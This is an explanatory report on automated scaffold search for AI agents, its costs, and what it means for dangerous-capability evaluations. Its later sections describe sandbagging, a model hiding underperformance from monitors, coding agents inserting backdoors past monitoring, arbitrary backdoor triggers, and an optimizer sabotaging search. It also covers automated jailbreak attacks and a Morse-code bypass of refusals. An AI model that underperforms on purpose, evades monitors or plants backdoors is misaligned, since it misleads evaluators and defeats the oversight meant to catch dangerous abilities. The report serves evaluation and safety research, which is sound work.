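Within two days, the two best optimizers came within two points of the human-built scaffolds. Most of the gain was in research, where the optimizers added web tools that the seed lacked. In office work, where a good scaffold depends on specialised procedures, no optimizer gained more than 3.3 points. Huang and colleagues call Sol's lead on general tasks a milestone, but that lead is two tasks out of 64, and they ran each search only once.

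The choice of tasks may also have favoured the leading optimizers. Huang and colleagues tried candidate tasks with 12 scaffolds and kept those on which better scaffolds scored higher. Four models had written these scaffolds, and three of them later took the first three places among the nine contestants. They may simply be the strongest models, but the benchmark consists of tasks on which the kind of improvement such models make raises scores.

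On Terminal-Bench 2, the Meta-Harness search scored slightly higher than most human-built scaffolds but lower than the best one. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a similarly small lead of 2.5 points over Terminus-KIRA. Automated search therefore seems to roughly match good public scaffolds on many tasks, and there is little evidence yet that it far exceeds them.

### How much work people put in

Good public scaffolds are a demanding standard because most models never get that much scaffold work. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did lighter elicitation for the others. A company adapting a model to its own paperwork may spend only an afternoon on the prompt.

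*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) says that building scaffolds takes intensive, specialised engineering that people have to repeat for every domain. It proposes automating both the improvement of the scaffold and the design of the search that improves it. In VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues similarly say that the manual cycle of running an agent, reading its failures and revising it is slow and hard to scale.

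### What a search costs and how long it takes

An optimizer model can write a new scaffold in minutes, but testing it takes much longer because every candidate has to attempt the tasks from start to finish. *HarnessFlow* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of searching over whole scaffolds, and *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* notes that such a search can therefore take far fewer steps than a search over a single prompt.

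Take a search on the scale of Meta-Harness, with 60 candidates and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. If every candidate tries every task once, that makes

$$60\times 89=5{,}340\ \text{rollouts}$$

At an assumed $0.50 per rollout, 5,340 rollouts would cost $2,670. The price varies widely with the model and the task. Hugging Face's legal search cost about $2 per run, which would raise the total to $10,680. Running each task four times to reduce noise would quadruple either figure.

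Assuming again, this time that an engineer-week costs an employer $5,000, two to three weeks of tuning would cost $10,000 to $15,000, not counting the engineer's own test runs. On these figures, a search at $0.50 per rollout with one run per task costs much less than careful manual work. At $2 per rollout, or with four runs per task, it costs about the same. At $2 per rollout and with four runs per task, the search costs $42,720, roughly three to four times as much as the manual work.

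The optimizer model is usually a smaller expense. In Evo-Bench, it cost less than $1 per search for DeepSeek V4 Pro, less than $40 for GLM-5.2 and more than $500 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 2.8 points higher than GLM-5.2. These figures exclude the cost of running the target. Each round took 224 rollouts, because some tasks needed three attempts, so a full 20-round search took 4,480.

Time works differently from money, because many rollouts can run at once. If a rollout takes 20 minutes on average, 5,340 of them would take 74 days one after another but only 18 hours with 100 running in parallel. More machines stop helping at some point, since the optimizer needs the results of one round before it can plan the next. With *K* rounds, *t*<sub>write</sub> for the time it takes to write the candidates and *t*<sub>slow</sub> for the slowest rollout in a round, the search takes at least

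$$T\geq K\,(t_{\text{write}}+t_{\text{slow}})$$

Suppose a search has 20 rounds, and in each round the optimizer writes for ten minutes and the slowest task takes an hour. The search takes at least 23 hours, however many machines it has. The optimizer spends only about three of those hours writing, so one that wrote ten times faster would save three hours.

The same limit applies to an engineer who tests each change before making the next. When a task takes an agent an hour, the engineer's reading and writing is likely to be the slowest step, so an automated search that runs overnight has a clear advantage. If a task takes several days, both would spend most of their time waiting, and whichever needed fewer rounds would finish sooner.

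Some methods therefore try to learn more from each rollout. *AutoSaddler* saves rollouts by testing candidates selectively. It reports 67.7 percent on development tasks from GAIA2, another test of assistants, after 391 rollouts, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5 percent after 1,400. AutoSaddler's optimizer cost somewhat more per edit. A trained editor like the one in Harness-R1 uses most of its rollouts during training. It can then write a useful patch from ten failures without testing anything, although a careful developer would still test the patch.

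### Whether search will routinely outpace people

The case for automated search rests more on how little elicitation most models receive than on the best search results. If engineers have time to tune only two models carefully, an average automated search run on every model will draw out more ability overall. Search can also run on the day a model is released and on tasks that have no available specialist. The optimizer model, its main component, improves with every new release, as successive GPT models did on OfficeQA.

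Sceptics can point out that the large gains mostly come from poor seeds. An optimizer that adds web tools to an agent without any does what a developer would do in the first hour. When the seed was already adequate, a search could show no gain, as in the Terminal-Bench experiment with 34 unseen tasks. Human engineers also share their work, so a developer who installs a good public scaffold gets the benefit of thousands of hours of other people's work for free. Optimizers can copy public scaffolds too, but then the people who wrote them deserve part of the credit.

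Current optimizers also have weaknesses that more speed would not fix. Huang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.6 Sol reacted to total scores without working out what had caused the failures. When changes for one kind of task harmed another, it routed each kind to its own set of instructions instead of looking for a mechanism that suited both. Most of the other optimizers stopped before using up their budget, because their code was invalid or they were stuck in loops. The two models tested with 24, 36 and 48 hours did better with each extension, so some of these weaknesses may lessen as models learn to keep working.

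People still do much of the work in every search described here. They choose the tasks, write or check the grader, supply the seed, decide what the search may edit and set the budget. This work can take longer than the search itself. To build Evo-Bench, Huang and colleagues tested 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 scaffolds, about 28,000 evaluations in all, before the comparison began. A developer with one product needs far less preparation, but still needs enough realistic tasks and a score that rises only when the work improves.

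Someone also has to check the scores for each type of task, because the overall score can rise while some of them fall. With GLM-5.2 as the target, Qwen3.7-Max produced a scaffold that raised the overall Evo-Bench score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

Most of this preparation only has to be done once. A team can reuse its tasks and grader for the next model, so a second search needs little more than money and a day or two. Manual tuning is also quicker the second time, but it still requires an engineer. Search should therefore have the largest advantage for organisations that test many models on the same kind of work, and the smallest for new kinds of work that nobody knows how to grade. In practice, automated search and manual tuning are hard to separate, because engineers now use the same coding agents when they edit scaffolds themselves.

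### Whether new models reopen the gap

How much any of this matters depends on how far below its best a new model initially scores. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how training can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. The model may get used to the order in which that scaffold presents earlier steps, and do worse when another scaffold changes it. It may also come to rely on the scaffold's cues for when to reflect or stop, and fail to plan without them. Such a model would initially score below its best in every other scaffold, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3, and somebody would have to close the gap again after each release.

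Developers are trying to train models to do nearly as well in unfamiliar scaffolds as in familiar ones. KAT-Coder's developers trained it in several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, and varied how its context was managed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used many small scaffolds built from interchangeable parts, because finished products steer a model with many instructions and safeguards of their own. If such training works, engineers and optimizers will find little to repair when a new model is put in an unfamiliar scaffold.

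Even a model that copes with any scaffold cannot guess a company's date conventions or use a tool it doesn't have, so some gaps would remain. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the tasks themselves, which raised its success rate from 44.3 to 59.2 percent. They then had to train a new editor for the stronger model, and its patches added another 5.0 points, about half of what the first editor had added to the original model.

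## What automated search means for claims about the most a model can do

Before deciding how to release a model, developers and governments test it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of their decisions depend on a claim that the model lacks such an ability. Automated search makes these claims harder to support, because anyone with access to the model can keep searching for better scaffolds long after the test.

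### A floor without a ceiling

Suppose a developer adds extra safeguards to any model that can complete half the tasks in a hacking test. Its evaluators try 40 scaffolds, and with the best one the model completes 42 percent of a held-out set. This shows that the model can score about 42 percent, since anyone can rerun that scaffold, but it doesn't rule out a score of 50 percent, because the evaluators tried only 40 of the many possible scaffolds.

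Let *s(H)* be the true average score with scaffold *H* and fixed weights, 𝓗 the set of feasible scaffolds, and 𝓗<sub>t</sub> the scaffolds that people or programs have tried by time *t*. The best score reached so far is

$$L_t=\max_{H\in\mathcal H_t}s(H)\ \leq\ \max_{H\in\mathcal H}s(H)$$

The set 𝓗<sub>t</sub> only grows, so the floor *L<sub>t</sub>* can rise over time but never fall. In HarnessOpt-Bench, for example, an evaluator who had only the oldest GPT optimizer would have underestimated DeepSeek-V4-Flash by at least 30 points on office questions, because the same weights scored that much higher with the newest one. Evaluators can also overestimate the floor if they measure it on the search set, where the best score is partly luck.

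A failed search is still some evidence. Suppose the evaluators begin with a probability *p* that some feasible scaffold reaches 50 percent, and their search would find such a scaffold with probability *d* if one existed. After the search fails, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{reachable}\mid\text{search failed})=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 30 percent and *d* is 60 percent, the result is about 15 percent. If *d* is only 10 percent, the result is about 28 percent, so the evaluators have learned almost nothing from the failure. They rarely know *d*, and a large budget does not guarantee that it is high, because a search can use thousands of rollouts on variations of one poor design.

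OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that other prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning could bring out more. Yet some of its conclusions depend on scores staying low. The company decided that Astra did not need OpenAI's strictest biological safeguards because the model scored below the threshold for them on all four tests now in use. If a later search pushed one of those scores over the threshold, it would weaken that conclusion, even though the model had not changed.

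### What people can extract and what inputs can unlock

Evaluators can still seek an upper bound if they specify whose efforts it covers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a substitution method in which evaluators replace the people or the model they are worried about with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in fails, the original should fail too. The paper distinguishes two uses of this method.

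Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Redwood Research treats this mainly as a comparison of labour and skill. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. The team can also use any new scaffold available to the public.

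With automated search, one person with a good optimizer model and a few thousand dollars can test more scaffolds than a small team could write by hand. Evaluators therefore need to compare budgets, optimizer models, practice tasks and graders as well as the number of people. They can also use search themselves, and can often afford to run it longer than a lone attacker can.

Search may also find strategies that a human red team would overlook. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, requested scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A red team that modelled its scaffolds on how people work might never allow for such frequent scoring.

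Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns what a model might do, even if nobody is trying to misuse it, when something in its deployment inputs triggers dangerous behaviour. For example, a coding agent might write secure programs in every test but insert a backdoor when it sees signs that it is working for a real company. To estimate the worst case, a red team can prompt the model to insert backdoors and measure how many get past the company's monitoring.

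Automated search can look for inputs that trigger such behaviour, as *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) does for agents that operate a computer. The researchers started with harmless tasks and had a model write variations of the instructions. An agent carried these out, and GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Haiku revised them based on what the agent did, until the agent caused harm that the instructions had not called for. The researchers tested agents including OpenAI's Operator and Claude 4.5 Opus.

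Even many safe runs don't prove that a model has no harmful inputs, although a single harmful run proves that it has one. Search is especially weak when the harmful behavior has an arbitrary trigger. Suppose a model behaves differently only when it reads a certain string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion possible strings, and one with seven correct letters gets the same score as one with none, so the optimizer model can't use the scores to get closer to the trigger.

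### What evaluators and companies commit to

UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments, written as a checklist with three aims. The first is scientific rigour, which requires a suitable baseline, a pilot study, a specified type of analysis, and protection against test data leaking into development. The second is sharing knowledge, which means reporting failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't retry what failed. The third is craftsmanship, which includes fixing egregious failures, giving the model appropriate tools, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

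Automated search suits much of the protocol, although AISI's summary of it does not mention search. A program can record every failed candidate, which people often neglect to do. It can also keep trying prompts after a person would have stopped, though it cannot try them all. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to model attackers who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Automated search makes differences in technical skill matter less, because an attacker can pay for an optimizer model that supplies some of that skill.

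*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists both proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models as elements of a valid assessment, but the two can conflict. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol performed far below its ability with ARC Prize's uniform scaffold. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator has to fit the scaffold to that model.

No single international guidance document resolves this problem. A best-practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, leaves the design of agent scaffolds to other publications, including one from METR.

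Companies' safety frameworks describe how they will test for and respond to dangerous abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 34 percent. Among the elicitation commitments the review quotes, one from Microsoft names prompt optimization and multi-agent setups.

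Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised in February, keeps that commitment. Evaluators are to fine-tune the model for the ability being tested, or prompt and scaffold it to perform as well as possible, for example with a multi-agent setup, prompt optimization, and whichever tools help most. Microsoft also says the resources used for elicitation should be extrapolated to those of the relevant attackers, which is the comparison that human-bounding elicitation requires.

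The text gives no minimum budget, optimizer model or number of candidates. Thirty rollouts with a small model and 10,000 with the best available one could both count as prompt optimization. Stelling and colleagues criticize the frameworks in general for vague commitments that outsiders cannot check. This vagueness could matter in court, since a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation.

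Microsoft screens the models covered by its framework with general benchmarks at least every six months, and cites progress in fine-tuning and tooling as the reason. Models with frontier capabilities get a deeper assessment, which includes elicitation. Microsoft repeats this assessment if there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", and its examples concern fine-tuning. A better optimizer model from another company could increase what the deployed model can do without anyone changing that model. The framework does not specify whether this would count as a material change.

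In its card for Astra, OpenAI says it tried a variety of methods to elicit the model's capabilities, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", but that description doesn't show whether people or a program wrote the scaffolds. OpenAI gives much more detail about automated search for attacks. Attacker models write prompts meant to get past Astra's refusals, and in some tests they adapt to its answers over several turns. OpenAI reports how well the refusals hold up as the attacker gets more attempts, and a model passes at *n* attempts only if all *n* fail.

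Developers could report capability elicitation in the same way, by giving the best held-out score after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rollouts. If the curve was still rising at the end, the final score would probably understate what the model can do. A flat curve would be weaker evidence that the score was near the model's maximum, since the search might be stuck.

OpenAI does correct for refusals. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63 percent. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised this to 90 percent, above the expert baseline of 80 percent. OpenAI calls such adjusted scores a conservative upper bound, but they adjust only for refusals. Questions that Astra tried and got wrong still count as wrong, and it might have answered some of them correctly with a better scaffold.

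### Whether search favours evaluators or later users

Evaluators can run a search before anyone outside the company has access to the model. They may also have a version trained to comply with every request, so refusals do not limit the search. If they publish the seed, the optimizer model, the budget and the score after each round, another team can repeat the search or double its budget. A statement that skilled engineers spent three weeks on elicitation is hard to check in this way.

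Evaluators may get a few weeks with a model that people will use for years. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its agent-based tests of how easily Astra's behaviour can be monitored, and OpenAI notes that limited testing time reduced the depth of the analysis. Later users also try tasks that the evaluators did not think of, and use optimizer models that did not exist at release.

The number of users matters too. If each of *N* independent searches has a small chance *q* of finding a much better scaffold, the chance that at least one succeeds is

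$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With *q* at 2 percent, a single search before release will almost certainly miss the scaffold, but there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 100 later searches will find it. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, and real searches are less so because users share optimizer models and starting scaffolds. But users also publish scaffolds that work, so others can use one after a single search has found it.

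*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, reports that people discovered only after one system's release that it would answer dangerous requests written in Morse code. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful ability.

However, most later users are not trying to do harm, and malicious users face obstacles that evaluators do not. A company that hosts its own model can refuse their requests and monitor their accounts, and thousands of similar dangerous requests would stand out. An attacker also needs a way to score candidate prompts or designs, which is hard for many dangerous tasks. Evaluators of a hosted model can also use each new optimizer model, so later users gain a lasting advantage only if the evaluators stop testing.

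### Open weights, restricted access, margins and repeated tests

Evaluators are in a much weaker position once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run searches on private machines, remove the refusals and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could approximate the efforts of the entire machine-learning research community. The developer would have to forecast how far scaffolds and training methods will improve over the model's useful life, and decide before release whether the result would be acceptable.

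With a hosted model, the developer can restrict or withdraw access when a later search finds something alarming. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would first offer the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers. Such limits reduce the number of people who can search and leave time to react. They do nothing about information an attacker already has, and they fail if someone steals the weights.

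A safety margin allows for elicitation that nobody has found yet. With *S* for the best score found, *m* for the margin and *T* for the threshold, the developer treats the model as below the threshold only if

$$S+m<T$$

In the hacking example, a margin of ten points would trigger the safeguards, because 42 + 10 is more than 50. Choosing *m* is difficult because the gains from search vary widely. StarHarness gained 15 to 32 points on held-out business tasks, while the search by Wang and colleagues gained nothing on 34 unseen terminal tasks. A margin of 30 points would place many harmless models above the threshold, but a margin of 5 would have been far too small for the business tasks. The remaining gap is probably smaller after a thorough search, but these results do not show by how much.

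On OpenAI's test of correcting laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45.4 percent after the adjustment for refusals, 8.6 points below the threshold of 54. OpenAI applied its High safeguards anyway because Astra exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests at that level. If the decision had depended on this test alone, a modestly better scaffold could have changed it.

Repeated testing replaces a permanent claim with a series of temporary ones. Redwood Research proposes treating a deployment as fixed for a period, testing it under slightly pessimistic assumptions, and testing again as scaffolding and training methods advance. On a six-month schedule like Microsoft's, evaluators could still miss a jump in optimizer quality for most of that time, so they could also repeat the search whenever a clearly better optimizer model appears. This would take fairly little extra work because they could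 reuse the tasks and grader, though they would need some fresh held-out tasks. Retesting helps only if the developer can act on a bad result, so it offers much less protection for open weights.

### Abilities without a cheap and safe grader

A search may need thousands of scored rollouts. For some kinds of hacking this is practical, because a program can check whether an agent has captured a planted file on an isolated network. For biological weapons, the real outcome is too dangerous to test, and even studies of how much a model helps people with harmless laboratory work are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore use questions about laboratory work as a proxy.

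A search on a proxy finds scaffolds that do well on the proxy, whether or not they improve the ability it stands for. For example, a scaffold that eliminates implausible options would raise a multiple-choice score without making the model any better at helping someone in a laboratory. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety varies with the scaffold and the test format. It identifies dangerous scientific knowledge and hacking as the most urgent subjects for further work, since a misleading test format could have catastrophic consequences there. Two of the four tests that OpenAI used for its High biological threshold are multiple-choice.

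These tests are also small. With 60 questions, a score of 63 percent has a standard error of about 6 points. If evaluators hold out 24 of those questions, the standard error on the held-out set rises to almost 10 points. A search could easily overfit the other 36, and the held-out questions would be too few to measure the overfitting.

Another problem is that publishing a reproducible account of a successful search would reveal a scaffold that makes the model more dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Evaluators can give the details to a government institute and publish only the budget and the score, but most readers would then have to trust the institute's check.

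### Models that underperform

A low score can have ordinary causes that a search can fix. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records from agent tests and found problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. An optimizer model that reads records like these is well suited to finding the problems and repairing the scaffold.

A model might also sandbag, meaning that it underperforms on purpose, for example to appear safer than it is. Scaffold search is poorly suited to this problem because it doesn't change the model's weights. If the target model recognises a dangerous-capability test and sandbags under every candidate scaffold, all the scores will be low, and the optimizer model may conclude that the task is too hard. Fine-tuning can counter sandbagging directly by rewarding good performance.

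Redwood Research argues that sandbagging may be difficult in some cases. A model that holds back on only a few tasks may stand out because its scores on them will not fit the rest of its results. If it holds back on many tasks, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior. This protection is weaker when evaluators cannot predict how well the model should do, and it has other gaps. For example, if evaluators train the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five, the training may never affect sandbagging that is limited to one of the test tasks.

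Researchers have tested whether elicitation can recover hidden abilities by building models that have them. In experiments with password-locked models, they train a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They then apply an elicitation method without the password and check how much of the ability it recovers. *The Elicitation Game* later compared elicitation techniques on models with hidden abilities.

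These tests could give evaluators an estimate of *d*, the chance that a search finds a better scaffold if one exists. A search that recovered the hidden ability in six of ten locked models would have an estimated *d* of 60 percent for that kind of concealment. Redwood Research cautions that researchers build the locked models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might respond differently. It adds that a capable model could also underperform in the experiment itself, and that researchers can only check for abilities they already know how to bring out.

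More recent evidence makes the problem less hypothetical. Redwood Research thought the models of its time could barely reason about such a strategy, and that prompting a fully compliant model would usually be enough. In 2026, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when instructed to and hide this from monitors, and concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that tried. The experiment shows that Astra can do this, but not that it tends to. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring as "very worried" that Astra already does this on some safety-related tasks, though this is one person's concern rather than a measurement.

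The optimizer model could also hold back by writing plausible but weak scaffolds, blaming failures on the wrong cause or stopping early. The risk is greatest when the same model is both optimizer and target, because it could hold back in both the proposals and the runs. Redwood Research suggests a safeguard for reinforcement learning that would also suit scaffold search. One model proposes the strategies that people would suggest after long thought, another checks that the target carried them out competently, and a person steps in when performance looks suspiciously poor.

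Evaluators can also run the same search with optimizer models from different developers and compare the results. An older, weaker model might be a useful check because it is unlikely to be capable of sabotaging the search. Lin and colleagues found that small models wrote text updates to scaffolds about as well as large ones, although rewriting a whole program may require more skill. Relying only on older optimizers would reduce the risk of sabotage but widen the gap between what evaluators find and what later users can find with newer optimizers.
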